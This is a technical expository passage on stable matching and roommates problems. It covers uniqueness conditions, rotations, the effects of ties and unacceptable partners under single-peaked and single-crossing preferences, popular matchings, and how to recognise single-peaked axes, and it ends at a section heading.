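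The distinction between single-peaked and single-crossing preferences hardly mattered for narcissistic roommates, but it matters in two-sided markets. Suppose that in the temperature profile from section 1, which is narcissistic and single-peaked, agents 1 and 4 are students and agents 2 and 3 are tutors. Agent 1 prefers 2 to 3, agent 4 prefers 3 to 2, agent 2 prefers 4 to 1, and agent 3 prefers 1 to 4. As roommates, 2 and 3 would pair up and leave 1 with 4. As tutors they can't, and there are two stable matchings, one that gives the students their first choices and one that gives the tutors theirs. So Bartholdi and Trick's uniqueness theorem does not extend to two-sided markets.

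The stable matching is unique if all the students and tutors can be placed in one line on which their preferences over the whole group are narcissistic and single-crossing. Of any two tutors, each prefers itself to the other, so the preference between them must switch exactly once along the line, from the tutor nearer the front to the one nearer the back. Clark's condition requires this of the students' preferences. The same argument applies to the tutors' preferences, so the condition holds and there is only one stable matching.

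### Common rankings and assortative matching

If every tutor ranks the students by the same exam, the students can choose tutors in order of score (section 3). Numbering the students in that order, and giving each tutor the number of the student who chose them, satisfies Eeckhout's condition whatever the students' tastes. Clark's condition can still fail. If three students rank the tutors A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, their preferences form a majority cycle, so they can't be single-crossing in any order.

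A stable matching can be unique even without complete agreement on one side. *A Simple Sufficient Condition for a Unique and Student-Efficient Stable Matching* (Reny, 2020) allows students to disagree about two colleges as long as each college prefers the student who prefers it. Colleges can have several places here. To find a mutual top pair, we take any college that is some student's favourite and, among the students who like it best, choose the one it ranks highest. Any student with a different favourite disagrees with the chosen student about their two favourite colleges, so the first college must prefer the chosen student. Filling one place at a time in this way gives a unique stable matching. Every other matching, stable or not, is worse for at least one student, which is often not true of stable matchings.

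If both sides have a common ranking, the stable matching pairs students and tutors of equal rank, which economists call *assortative matching*. Gary Becker found the same pattern in his 1973 theory of marriage, in which partners produce something together and can divide it as they like. Suppose each side has two people, with abilities 1 and 2, and a couple's output is the product of their abilities. Pairing like with like produces 1 + 4 = 5, and the other pairing produces 2 + 2 = 4. Sorting produces more because a better partner adds more to the output of an abler person, a property called increasing differences. Eeckhout (2006) gives this property as a sufficient condition for a unique assortative matching, and derives a weaker, local version that is both necessary and sufficient.

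Increasing differences, a version of single-crossing for numerical utilities, also implies Clark's condition when partners can't divide their gains. Let a student with characteristic x get utility u(x, y) from a tutor with characteristic y, and suppose that for any y′ > y the difference u(x, y′) − u(x, y) rises with x. Then if a student prefers y′ to y, so does every student with a higher x, which is the first half of Clark's condition. The corresponding assumption about the tutors' utility gives the second half. Clark looks for assumptions like these because they guarantee a unique stable matching whatever characteristics the people in the market have.

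Without transfers, though, the unique stable matching need not be assortative. Suppose students live at kilometres 0 and 6 of a road, tutors live at kilometres 5 and 100, and everyone prefers a partner who lives closer. The student at 6 and the tutor at 5 are each other's first choice, so any stable matching pairs them and leaves the student at 0 with the tutor at 100. The assortative matching, which pairs students and tutors in order along the road, has a smaller total distance (99 kilometres rather than 101), but it isn't stable.

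In 2010, Patrick Legros and Andrew Newman gave a condition for sorting without transfers, which they called *co-ranking*. It requires that, for any two students and two tutors, pairing the higher student with the lower tutor and the lower student with the higher tutor is unstable, because either the two higher agents or the two lower agents prefer each other to their partners. If the condition holds, any unsorted matching has a blocking pair, so the sorted matching is the only stable one. If it fails for some group of four, the reversed pairing is stable in a market that consists of those four alone.

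Co-ranking implies Clark's condition, as Gokhale and colleagues note. If a student prefers the higher of two tutors, that student and the lower tutor don't prefer each other. Co-ranking then requires any higher student and the higher tutor to prefer each other, so every higher student also prefers the higher tutor, as Clark's condition requires. When ordered by position, the students and tutors on the road satisfy Clark's condition but not co-ranking.

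### Exact conditions

The criterion of Gutin and colleagues covers every two-sided market with strict preferences. To apply it, we first shorten the lists, much as Irving's algorithm does (section 1). If a tutor is some student's first choice, we delete every student ranked below that one from the tutor's list, and delete the tutor from those students' lists. We do the same with the roles reversed. Deletions may change who is first on a list and so allow more deletions. We continue until nothing more can be deleted, and call the result the *normal form*. It has the same stable matchings as the original market, and the order of the deletions doesn't affect it.

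In the three-by-three counterexample to Eeckhout's condition, the deletions go as follows.

1. Student 2's first choice is A, so A and student 3 delete each other.
2. Student 3's first choice is now B, so B and student 1 delete each other.
3. Student 1's first choice is now A, so A and student 2 delete each other.
4. Student 2's first choice is now B, so B and student 3 delete each other.
5. Student 3 has only C left, so C deletes students 1 and 2, and they delete C.

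Each list now has one name, and together the lists give the matching 1A, 2B, 3C. In the four-by-four market, the first round of deletions separates the two groups. After that, no more names can be deleted, and every list still has two.

Gutin and colleagues prove that the stable matching is unique exactly when every list in the normal form has one name. This is equivalent to the absence of the cycles mentioned in section 2. If every list has one name, the lists allow only one matching. For the converse, they show that giving each student the first name left on their list produces a stable matching, and so does giving each tutor the first name left on theirs. If there is only one stable matching, these two must be the same, so each student and their partner are each other's first remaining choice. The rule then deletes every name below the first, which leaves one name on each list.

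This describes all the markets with a unique stable matching. We can build them by starting with one name on each list and repeatedly adding names that the rule would delete, until the lists are complete. With two agents on each side, this produces seven markets for each of the two possible matchings, which accounts for the 14 profiles mentioned above. The description does not make uniqueness easier to check, since we can already check it by running the Gale-Shapley procedure from both sides.

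The theorem doesn't explain the effect of unequal numbers. Itai Ashlagi, Yash Kanoria and Jacob Leshno showed in 2017 that in large random markets with just one extra agent on one side, almost everyone has the same partner in every stable matching. Gutin and colleagues observe that the normal form of such a market has equal numbers on both sides, and they leave open why a single extra agent shrinks the normal form so much.

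A market with only one stable matching may gain another when some participants leave. If student 3 and tutor C leave the three-by-three market above, there are two stable matchings, one giving students 1 and 2 their first choices and the other giving tutors A and B theirs. Student 3's presence had kept the other students from their first choices, even though student 3 was matched with a last choice. Karpov (2019), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness consistency*, identifies the markets in which the stable matching remains the only one whichever of its couples leave.

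Karpov's condition extends Eeckhout's. It requires a stable matching whose couples can be ordered so that each student prefers their own tutor to the tutors of all later couples. There must also be an order of the same couples, possibly a different one, in which each tutor prefers their own student to the students of all later couples. If one order meets both requirements, this is Eeckhout's condition.

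This is enough because it makes the matching both the students' best stable matching and the tutors' best, so there can be no other. If the students' best stable matching were different, some students would have a different tutor in it and prefer that tutor. The student among them who is furthest forward in the first line would then prefer a tutor from a couple further back, which the line rules out. The same argument applies to the tutors, using the second line. Both lines still meet the condition when couples are removed.

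The condition is also necessary. When the students propose, the last tutor to get a proposal gets only one, from their own partner, so no other student prefers that tutor to their own tutor. We can build the first line by placing that couple at the back, removing it from the market, and repeating. We build the second line the same way, with the tutors proposing.

In this market the two lines have to be different:

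- student 1: A, B, C
- student 2: B, A, C
- student 3: A, C, B
- tutor A: 2, 1, 3
- tutor B: 3, 2, 1
- tutor C: 3, 2, 1

The stable matching is 1A, 2B, 3C. The line for the students' preferences is 1A, 2B, 3C, and the line for the tutors' preferences is 3C, 2B, 1A. No student and tutor rank each other first, so Eeckhout's condition fails, but the stable matching remains unique whichever couples leave. It may not remain unique if we split couples up. For example, there are two stable matchings if only students 2 and 3 and tutors A and B remain.

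The conditions differ in how much of the market they protect:

| Condition | Where it guarantees a unique stable matching | Is it also necessary for that? |
|---|---|---|
| Clark's no-crossing condition | every subgroup | no |
| A mutual top pair in every subgroup (α-reducibility) | every subgroup | yes |
| Eeckhout's sequential preference condition | every group of intact couples | no |
| Karpov's two lines | every group of intact couples | yes |
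| One name per list in the normal form | the market as a whole | yes |

### Rotations

When there are several stable matchings, we can get from the one that is best for the students to any other by a series of exchanges, which Robert Irving and Paul Leather called *rotations* in 1986. In each rotation, some students are arranged in a circle and each takes the next one's tutor. The new matching is stable, and no other stable matching lies between it and the old one. Each rotation leaves the students in the circle worse off and their tutors better off.

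The four-by-four market has two rotations. In one, students 1 and 2 swap tutors, and in the other, students 3 and 4 do. Either can happen without the other, so there are four stable matchings. In Gale and Shapley's example with three stable matchings, the first rotation moves all the students from their first choices to their second. The next moves them to their third, and can happen only after the first.

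In general, some rotations have others as prerequisites, and each stable matching corresponds to exactly one set of rotations that includes all the prerequisites of its members. A short list of rotations and their prerequisites can therefore describe a very large number of stable matchings. Each rotation involves at least two students and makes all of them worse off. A student can therefore take part in at most n − 1 rotations, so a market has at most n(n − 1)/2. The market with 40 agents on each side and a million stable matchings has only 20 rotations.

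Irving and Leather also showed that any pattern of prerequisites can occur in some market, and that counting stable matchings exactly is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Approximating the count is as hard as estimating how many sets of nodes contain no linked pair in a network with two groups of nodes and links only between the groups. Nobody has an efficient general method for this, and Martin Dyer and colleagues conjectured that none exists.

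### Do restricted preferences simplify the set of stable matchings?

A restriction that doesn't guarantee uniqueness might still limit the patterns of prerequisites. Cheng and Rosenbaum (2021) studied this in *Stable Matchings with Restricted Preferences* for several models, including the list and attribute models from section 3. In both, the restrictions stop limiting these patterns at a very small number of lists or attributes.

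If all the tutors use the same list, there is only one stable matching. If each tutor uses one of two lists and the students may have any preferences, every pattern of prerequisites occurs in some market. In the attribute model, six attributes are enough for every pattern. Under these restrictions, a market with a given pattern may need many more agents, but an efficient algorithm can construct one. So counting stable matchings, even approximately, is as hard with two lists on one side or with six attributes as it is in general.

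Prasad Chebolu and colleagues had already shown that approximately counting stable matchings is this hard with three attributes. They proved the same for agents who have positions and ideal points in a plane and rank each other by how close the others' positions are to their own ideal point. With one attribute, however, the rotations form a single chain in which each can be applied only after the one before it, so the number of stable matchings is the number of rotations plus one.

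When agents rank partners by one attribute, each wants either as much of it as possible or as little as possible, so each side has at most two rankings, one the reverse of the other. When they instead rank partners by distance on a line, an agent's ideal can be anywhere on it, and there can be as many rankings as agents. This allowed the market with paces and lesson times to have 2^(n/2) stable matchings. Chebolu and colleagues' results don't cover counting stable matchings in this one-dimensional distance model.

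Even if counting stable matchings is hard, one might want to draw one at random so as not to favour either side. A natural method is to start from any stable matching and repeatedly perform or undo a random rotation. Nayantara Bhatnagar and colleagues showed that this can take exponentially long even with two attributes or four lists. In their markets, d early rotations must all be performed before one central rotation, which must be performed before any of d later ones. Half of the 2^(d+1) stable matchings come before the central rotation and half come after it. To get from the first half to the second, the process must reach the one matching in which all d early rotations have been performed. When d = 20, the first half contains about a million matchings.

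Cheng and Rosenbaum had better results for the *range model*, where agents may depart only slightly from a consensus. In a market with range k, a tutor's positions on the students' lists differ by at most k − 1, and so do a student's positions on the tutors' lists. With range 1, all students rank the tutors identically, and all tutors rank the students identically. No fixed range allows every pattern of prerequisites among rotations. An algorithm can work through any pattern that does occur from one end to the other while keeping track of only O(k²) rotations at a time, however many agents there are.

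So when k is small, an algorithm can efficiently count the stable matchings exactly and draw one uniformly at random. It can also find the stable matching that treats the two sides most equally, meaning that the students' total rank for their partners is as close as possible to the tutors' total. Finding this matching is NP-hard without the restriction. The running time may grow very quickly with k, but for a fixed k it grows polynomially with the size of the market.

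## Do the guarantees survive ties and unacceptable partners?

Most of the results so far assume that agents can rank every possible partner in strict order, but real agents often can't. A hospital with hundreds of applicants may not be able to rank them all without ties, and a college that selects by exam score has no reason to prefer one of two students with the same score. Some pairs may also be unacceptable. In Swiss-system chess tournaments, for example, players only meet opponents with about the same score, and several opponents may suit a player equally well.

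A list has a *tie* if the agent is indifferent between two partners on it. A list is *incomplete* if it leaves out partners the agent finds unacceptable. Acceptance is mutual here, and everyone prefers any acceptable partner to being single. Unlike in Bade's model (section 4), an agent's own name therefore doesn't mark the point below which it would rather be alone.

Bredereck and colleagues worked out which guarantees for the roommates problem still hold with ties and unacceptable partners. The table below gives their results, with an extra column for preferences that aren't narcissistic.

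| Lists | No restriction | Single-peaked and single-crossing | Narcissistic, and single-peaked or single-crossing or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, no ties | may have no stable matching; order n² to decide | may have none; order n² to decide | always exactly one |
| Complete, with ties | NP-complete to decide | open | always at least one; order n² to find it |
| Incomplete, no ties | may have none; order n² to decide | may have none; order n² to decide | may have none or several; order n² to decide |
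| Incomplete, with ties | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

### What stability means with ties

In section 1, two agents blocked a matching if both strictly preferred each other to their partners. With ties, this definition gives *weak stability*. Under the stricter *strong stability*, two agents also block if one strictly prefers the other to their partner and the second is indifferent. Under *super-stability*, which is stricter still, they also block if both are indifferent. Bredereck and colleagues use weak stability, so "stable" below means weakly stable unless another version is named.

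A matching is stable exactly when it is stable for at least one way of breaking the ties. If a matching is stable and every agent breaks its ties in favour of its partner, no new blocking pair appears. Conversely, breaking ties never removes a strict preference, so a pair that blocked before still blocks afterwards.

In a two-sided market, this means that a stable matching always exists, because we can break the ties however we like and run the Gale-Shapley procedure. For roommates, it can matter how we break them. Take the four agents in section 1 who have no stable matching, and suppose agent 3 is now indifferent between 1 and 2:

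- agent 1: 2, 3, 4
- agent 2: 3, 1, 4
- agent 3: 1 and 2 tied, then 4

If we put 1 ahead of 2 in agent 3's list, we are back to the original example. If we put 2 ahead of 1, then 2 and 3 are each other's first choice, and matching 2 with 3 and 1 with 4 is stable.

There are 2^t ways to break t two-way ties. Running Irving's algorithm on each is practical for ten ties (1,024 runs) but not for a hundred. Eytan Ronn proved in 1990 that deciding whether a stable matching exists is NP-complete when ties are allowed, even if the lists are complete. Cseh, Irving and Manlove (2016) showed in *The Stable Roommates problem with short lists* that the problem is still NP-complete if nobody accepts more than three partners, but solvable in polynomial time if nobody accepts more than two.

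### Ties alone

The definitions need small changes when preferences can have ties. A narcissistic agent strictly prefers itself to everyone else. Preferences are single-peaked if no agent has a valley, which now means that the agent strictly prefers both outer partners to the middle one.

There are two natural versions of single-crossing. In the looser one, it must be possible to break the ties so that the resulting rankings are single-crossing. The stricter one, which Bredereck and colleagues call *tie-sensitive*, also restricts where the indifferent agents stand. For any two partners x and y, the agents who prefer x must come first along the line, then those who are indifferent, then those who prefer y (or the reverse). They give this example of the difference:

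- agent 1: 1 and 2 tied, then 3, 4
- agent 2: 1, 2, 4, 3
- agent 3: 4, 2, 3, 1
- agent 4: 4, 3, 2, 1

Only agent 1 prefers 3 to 4, only agent 4 prefers 3 to 2, and only agents 1 and 2 prefer 1 to 4, so the agents must be ordered 1, 2, 3, 4 or the reverse. If agent 1 breaks its tie between 1 and 2 in favour of 1, the profile is single-crossing. The original profile is not tie-sensitive single-crossing, because agent 2 prefers 1 to 2 and agents 3 and 4 prefer 2 to 1, so the indifferent agent 1 would have to be between agents 2 and 3 instead of at the end.

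The tie-sensitive version implies the looser one, because we can break every tie according to one fixed order of the agents. Everyone who was indifferent between two given partners then prefers the same one, so they join the group on one side of them and there is still at most one switch.

If the lists are complete and the preferences are narcissistic and single-peaked, the argument from section 2 still works if we redefine a mutual top pair as two agents who are each among the other's favourites, so that neither strictly prefers anybody else. The proof that such a pair exists goes as follows.

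1. Suppose agent x has a favourite y to its right, and w stands between them. Agent x strictly prefers itself to w, so it can't also strictly prefer y to w, since that would be a valley. So w is a favourite too.
2. Each agent therefore has at least one immediate neighbour among its favourites.
3. Go along the line from the left until you reach the first agent who has its left neighbour as a favourite. There must be one, because the last agent has no other neighbour.
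4. The agent just before it doesn't have its own left neighbour as a favourite, so it must have its right neighbour as one. These two are a mutual top pair.

As in section 2, we then match the two, remove them and repeat until everyone has a partner. This also covers narcissistic single-crossing preferences, because they are still single-peaked when there are ties (section 1).

Searching all pairs for a mutual top pair in every round would take time of order n³. Bredereck and colleagues reduce this to n² by having each agent read down its list one tied group at a time, moving to the next group only when everyone in the current one has left. A pair joins a queue when each agent is in the other's current group. Each agent reads its list only once, and no pair joins the queue twice.

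A shortcut is to have every agent break ties by listing the tied partners on its left first, from nearest to furthest, and then those on its right, also from nearest to furthest. For every k, the first k names on each list still form an unbroken stretch of the axis, so the new preferences are single-peaked and narcissistic without ties. By Bartholdi and Trick's theorem, they have exactly one stable matching, which is also stable for the original preferences. The procedure in section 3 finds it in linear time if the axis is known and comparisons take constant time.

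With ties, however, the stable matching may no longer be unique. In section 2, a mutual top pair blocked every matching that separated them, but now one of them may be just as happy with somebody else. In Bredereck and colleagues' simplest example, each of four agents ranks itself first and is indifferent between the other three. Nobody wants to switch, so all three ways of pairing them up are stable.

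A single tie is enough to lose uniqueness. In another of their examples, only agent 3 has one:

- agent 1: 1, 2, 3, 4
- agent 2: 2, 3, 1, 4
- agent 3: 3, then 2 and 4 tied, then 1
- agent 4: 4, 3, 2, 1

These preferences satisfy all three restrictions on the line 1, 2, 3, 4, and there are two stable matchings. One pairs 3 with 2 and 1 with 4, and the other pairs 3 with 4 and 1 with 2. Agents 2 and 4 both rank 3 first, so in each matching one of them would prefer to be with 3, but 3 is indifferent between them and has no reason to switch.

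Neither matching is strongly stable, because whichever of agents 2 and 4 is not matched with agent 3 strictly prefers 3 to its own partner, and 3 is indifferent between 2 and 4. The third matching, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, is not even weakly stable, because 1 and 2 prefer each other to their partners. So a weakly stable matching is still guaranteed to exist, but a strongly stable one is not, even with all three restrictions and only one tie.

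### Missing partners alone

Without ties, incomplete lists don't make the problem computationally harder. Dan Gusfield and Irving describe a simple modification of Irving's algorithm that takes O(n²) time to find a stable matching or show that none exists. But with incomplete lists, narcissistic single-peaked preferences no longer guarantee that a stable matching exists, or that there is only one.

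Uniqueness can fail when only one pair is missing. In this profile of Bredereck and colleagues', agents 2 and 3 don't accept each other:

- agent 1: 1, 2, 3, 4
- agent 2: 2, 4, 1
- agent 3: 3, 1, 4
- agent 4: 4, 3, 2, 1

The preferences are narcissistic and single-peaked on the axis 1, 2, 3, 4, and there are two stable matchings. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives agents 1 and 4 their first choices, and pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives agents 2 and 3 theirs. If agents 2 and 3 had accepted each other, single-peakedness would have made them each other's first choice. Agent 3 stands between 2 and 4, so agent 2 would have ranked 3 above 4. Agent 2 stands between 1 and 3, so agent 3 would have ranked 2 above 1. The only stable matching would then have paired 2 with 3 and 1 with 4.

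Existence fails in the following profile, which is narcissistic and single-peaked on the axis 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, 6:

- agent 1: 1, 5, 2
- agent 2: 2, 1, 3
- agent 3: 3, 2, 4
- agent 4: 4, 3, 5
- agent 5: 5, 4, 1, 6
- agent 6: 6, 5

Agents 1 to 5 form a circle in which each ranks the previous agent first and the next one second, with 5 coming before 1. As section 2 showed, a circle like this with an odd number of members has no stable matching. Agent 6 doesn't change this, because agent 5 prefers both of its neighbours in the circle to 6.

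The profile is also single-crossing, since at most two agents have a preference between any two partners. The proof from section 2 fails because an agent's favourite no longer has to be its neighbour on the axis. Agent 1's favourite is 5, although 4 lies between them, because 1 doesn't accept 4.

Narcissistic single-crossing preferences also need not be single-peaked when lists are incomplete. With complete lists they always are, but the proof uses how neighbouring agents rank each other. If two agents don't accept each other, neither has a preference between itself and the other. Bredereck and colleagues give a six-agent profile that is narcissistic and single-crossing but not single-peaked. Among partners 1, 5 and 6, agent 1 ranks 6 last, agent 2 ranks 1 last, and agent 3 ranks 5 last, so no axis makes all the preferences single-peaked.

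Without ties, the same agents are single in every stable matching, even when some partners are unacceptable. This can fail when there are also ties. Suppose student 1 prefers tutor A to tutor B, student 2 accepts only A, and A is indifferent between the two students. Matching only student 1 with A is stable, since A won't switch to student 2. Matching 1 with B and 2 with A is also stable, since A won't switch to student 1. As Chen notes, finding the largest stable matching in a two-sided market with ties and incomplete lists is NP-hard, even if only one side has ties, each list has at most one tie, and each tie involves only two partners at the bottom of the list.

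### Ties and missing partners together

Deciding whether a stable roommates matching exists is NP-complete when preferences can have ties and leave out unacceptable partners. Bredereck and colleagues' main result is that the problem remains NP-complete even when preferences are narcissistic, single-peaked and single-crossing in the tie-sensitive sense. They prove this by translating the *independent set* problem into a roommates problem. The independent set problem asks whether a network has k vertices with no edge between any two of them, and it is NP-complete even if every vertex has at most three edges.

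The translation uses two building blocks. The first is a *selector group* of five agents, who form a circle like the one in the last example. The fifth agent, called the *selector*, also accepts a set X of outsiders, is indifferent between them, and prefers all of them to the others in its circle. The five can't form a stable matching among themselves, so in any stable matching the selector has a partner from X. The other four then pair up, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4.

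There are 2k selector groups, k of type A and k of type B. Their selectors have to pick the k vertices of the independent set. The second building block is a circle of ten agents for each vertex, who rank one another and some outsiders as follows:

- Agent 1 ranks 10 first, then the A-selectors, then 2.
- Agent 10 ranks 9 first, then the B-selectors, then 1.
- Agents 3, 5, 7 and 9 rank the previous agent in the circle first, then the next one.
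- Agents 2, 4, 6 and 8 rank the previous agent first, then at most one agent from another vertex's circle, then the next agent.

An A-selector's set X contains agent 1 from every circle, and a B-selector's contains agent 10 from every circle. A network with v vertices needs 10v + 10k agents.

1. In a stable matching, every B-selector is with agent 10 of some circle. We say that it has selected that vertex. Since two selectors can't share a partner, they select k different vertices.
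2. Agent 10 would leave the selector for agent 9. So 9 must have someone it likes better than 10, which can only be 8.
3. Agent 8 prefers 7 to 9, so 7 must be with someone it prefers to 8, which can only be 6. In the same way, 5 is with 4, and 3 is with 2.
4. That leaves agent 1, whom agent 2 prefers to 3. Agent 1 must therefore be with an A-selector, or it would be single and would block the matching with 2. This is why each selected vertex needs two selectors.
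5. Agents 2, 4, 6 and 8 of a selected vertex are now with their last choices, so each would leave for the agent it accepts from another circle.

Every edge of the network connects two of these agents. If two selected vertices share an edge, the agents on that edge prefer each other to their partners, so the matching isn't stable. A stable matching can therefore exist only if the k selected vertices are an independent set.

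Conversely, if the network has an independent set of size k, we get a stable matching by letting the selectors pick its vertices. In all the other circles, we pair 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, which gives every even-numbered agent their first choice, so they don't want to switch. The ties are needed because agent 1 of an unselected vertex would rather be with any A-selector than with agent 2, and the A-selectors have no reason to switch only because they are indifferent between vertices.

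Bredereck and colleagues colour the edges so that no two edges of the same colour meet at a vertex, then use the colours to decide which agents each edge connects. By Vizing's theorem, four colours are enough if every vertex has at most three edges. An edge of the first colour connects agent 2 in one circle to agent 2 in the other, an edge of the second colour does the same for agent 4, and so on. Each even-numbered agent from 2 to 8 therefore accepts at most one agent from outside its circle.

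The colouring also helps keep the preferences single-peaked. The axis has a separate stretch for each colour, and the agents for each edge stand together within it. For an edge of the first colour between vertices u and w, the order is agent 1 of u, agent 2 of u, agent 1 of w, agent 2 of w. Agent 2 of u ranks itself first, then its left neighbour, then agent 2 of w on its right, then agent 3 of u, who stands further right in the stretch for the next colour, so its ranking has no valley along the axis. The profile is tie-sensitive single-crossing under any ordering of the agents because, for any two partners, either everyone who accepts both compares them the same way, or only two agents accept both.

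### Why short lists weaken the restrictions

These preferences satisfy all three restrictions partly because most of the lists are short. Apart from the selectors and agents 1 and 10 in each circle, nobody accepts more than three partners. Schlotter and Cseh (2022), in *Maximum-utility popular matchings with bounded instability*, point out that a list of two partners is single-peaked on any axis, and a list of three is single-peaked unless the last choice lies between the other two on the axis. On a given axis, four of the six possible rankings of three partners are single-peaked, compared with only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten.

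Single-crossing is also a weak condition when lists are short, since it says nothing about two partners unless at least three agents accept both. With only two such agents, the preference can't switch more than once. So the hardness result doesn't mean that the restrictions are useless in a market where people accept most of the others. It leaves open what happens if only a few pairs are unacceptable. (Section 7 covers the difficulty of recognising the restrictions when lists have gaps.)

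Adding the missing names at the bottom of each list doesn't strengthen the result, because the completed preferences may not be single-peaked. In the six-agent profile with the circle of five, for example, they would be narcissistic but have no stable matching, because whichever member of the circle was matched with agent 6 would still prefer the next member. By the theorem for complete lists, these preferences can't be single-peaked on any axis.

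Bredereck and colleagues could not settle how hard it is to decide whether a stable matching exists when lists are complete and may contain ties, and preferences are single-peaked and single-crossing but not narcissistic. Section 4 showed that a stable matching may not exist in this case even without ties. *Manipulating the outcome of stable matching and roommates problems* (2022) proves that the roommates problem with complete lists is NP-complete even if every agent either has no ties or is indifferent between everybody. An indifferent agent's list has no valley on any axis, but the strict lists in the proof don't have to be single-peaked on a common axis, so the result doesn't answer the question.

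### Popular matchings

Some problems remain hard on these restricted preferences even when a stable matching is easy to find. One of them concerns *popular* matchings. A matching is popular if it never loses a vote against another matching, where each agent votes for the matching that gives it the better partner and abstains if it has the same partner in both.

Without ties, every stable matching is popular. Suppose the agents vote between a stable matching M and another matching. If two agents are partners in the other matching but not in M, at least one of them votes for M, because otherwise they would block M. Agents who are single in the other matching either vote for M or abstain. M therefore gets at least half the votes.

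The converse is false. *Polynomially tractable cases in the popular roommates problem* (Bérczi-Kovács, Cseh and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example in which the first three agents have the same lists as in section 1, without the tie, and agent 4 ranks the others 3, 2, 1. There is no stable matching, but pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 is popular. It ties two to two against pairing 2 with 3 and 1 with 4, which agents 2 and 3 prefer and agents 1 and 4 do not. It wins three to one against pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4.

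For roommates, deciding whether a popular matching exists is NP-complete, even if the lists are complete and have no ties. This hardness result applies only when the number of agents is even. If the number is odd and the lists are complete, a matching is popular only if it is stable, so Irving's algorithm determines whether a popular matching exists.

In two-sided markets, a popular matching always exists because a stable one does. The aim is to find popular matchings that are larger than the stable ones. Suppose student 1 accepts only tutor A, student 2 prefers A to B, tutor A prefers student 2 to student 1, and B accepts only student 2. The only stable matching pairs 2 with A and leaves the other two single. Pairing 1 with A and 2 with B gives everyone a partner, and the only blocking pair is 2 and A. The vote between the two matchings is a tie, and the larger one is also popular.

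Schlotter and Cseh proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-sided market has a popular matching that is larger than a stable one and has at most one blocking pair. This holds even if there are no ties, nobody accepts more than three partners, and preferences are single-peaked and single-crossing. Their definition of single-crossing is stricter than Bredereck and colleagues', because it requires that the missing names can be filled in so that the complete lists are single-crossing. They also studied a version in which each pair has a utility and the goal is a popular matching whose total utility meets a given threshold. This problem is also NP-complete under the same restrictions, even if only one pair has nonzero utility.

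The problem becomes easier if everyone on one side ranks the other side in the same order, apart from the partners they don't accept. If we allow at most k blocking pairs, we can try every set of up to k pairs and remove them from the market. Any suitable matching that only those pairs block is stable in what remains. Because one side shares a ranking, the remaining market has only one stable matching (section 5), so we check one candidate per set. If m is the number of acceptable pairs, this takes time of order m^(k+1). The method needs strict rankings. With ties, finding a popular matching of high enough utility is NP-complete even for k = 1 and with a common ranking on both sides.

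### Adding places to get strong stability

Weak stability may not be enough when schools or hospitals must treat equal candidates equally. In Chile and Hungary, for example, a college cannot reject a student while admitting others with the same score. This requires strong stability, and a strongly stable matching does not always exist. Ranjan, Nasre and Nimbhorkar (2024), in *Optimal Capacity Modification for Stable Matchings with Ties*, studied whether hospitals can solve this problem by adding places, assuming that the doctors' lists have no ties.

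Adding places at a hospital can leave the market without a strongly stable matching. Suppose four doctors apply to one hospital, which ranks doctors 1 and 2 equally and prefers them to doctors 3 and 4, whom it also ranks equally. With one place, there is no strongly stable matching, because whichever of 1 and 2 is left unmatched forms a blocking pair with the hospital. A strongly stable matching exists with two places, but not with three, and exists again with four.

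Adding enough places always works, because every doctor can have a first choice once each hospital has room for all its applicants. If no tie includes more than ℓ + 1 doctors, ℓ extra places per hospital are enough. Ranjan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for minimizing the total number of extra places. But minimizing the largest increase at any one hospital is NP-hard, even if the doctors' preferences are single-peaked and all the hospitals use a common ranking. Without ties, a common ranking would guarantee a unique stable matching with no extra places.

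## How can one tell whether a market's preferences have this structure?

The fast procedure in section 3 is safe only if we know that the preferences are narcissistic and single-peaked. Sometimes we know the axis from the subject matter, as with room temperature, and can apply section 1's test to each list. This takes one step per name, or order n² steps in total. If we don't know the axis, there are n!/2 candidates, counting an axis and its mirror image as one, which comes to 1,814,400 for ten agents.

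### Building the axis from the ends inwards

With narcissistic preferences there is only one candidate, which we can read off two lists (section 3), so we only have to check the other lists against it. Without narcissism we have to build the axis step by step. Elkind and colleagues describe a method that starts at the ends, combining ideas of Doignon and Falmagne with those of Escoffier and colleagues. Take these five agents:

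- agent 1: 5, 2, 1, 3, 4
- agent 2: 2, 3, 5, 1, 4
- agent 3: 2, 5, 3, 1, 4
- agent 4: 5, 2, 1, 4, 3
- agent 5: 2, 5, 1, 4, 3

1. Agents 1, 2 and 3 rank 4 last, and agents 4 and 5 rank 3 last. Nobody's last choice can lie between two other partners on the axis, because that would be a valley. So 4 and 3 are the two ends, and we can put 4 on the left.
2. Cross out 3 and 4. Everyone ranks 1 last among the remaining three, so 1 must go next to one of the ends. Agent 2 settles which, because it prefers both 2 and 3 to 1. If 1 stood next to 3, it would lie between 2 and 3, and agent 2 would have a valley. So 1 goes next to 4.
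3. That leaves 2 and 5. Agent 2 prefers both 2 and 3 to 5, so 5 can't lie between them. The axis is 4, 1, 5, 2, 3.

If three partners are last at the same step, no axis exists (section 1). The method also stops without an axis when the lists require two places for one partner, or the same place for two partners. Elkind and colleagues prove that the method finds an axis whenever one exists.

Some profiles have several axes. If agent 2 had ranked 5 above 3, all five agents would have had 2 and 5 as their top two, and 4, 1, 2, 5, 3 would also have been an axis. Doignon and Falmagne showed that we can get every axis from any one of them by reversing groups that all agents rank above everybody else. Chen and Finnendahl (2017), in *On the Number of Single-Peaked Narcissistic or Single-Crossing Narcissistic Preference Profiles*, point out that a narcissistic single-peaked profile has only one axis,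 apart from its mirror image.

Bartholdi and Trick solved the problem first, using a different method. Their table has a column for each partner and, for every agent and every k, a row with 1 in the columns of the agent's top k choices and 0 elsewhere. For example, agent 1's top three choices give a row with 1 in columns 1, 2 and 5. With the columns in the order 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, this row becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The profile is single-peaked exactly when the columns can be reordered so that the 1s in every row are consecutive, which is called the *consecutive-ones property*. Booth and Lueker's 1976 algorithm tests for this property in time proportional to the size of the table. The table has about n³ entries, so this method takes order n³ time, while building the axis from the ends takes order n².

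Even a test that takes order n² time is no faster than Irving's algorithm, which finds a stable matching without assuming any structure in the preferences. So testing first saves no time if the agents need only one matching and have strict, complete lists. It can be worthwhile if the same agents will need many matchings, because preferences stay single-peaked when agents leave, so one test covers every subgroup.

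### Finding the single-crossing line

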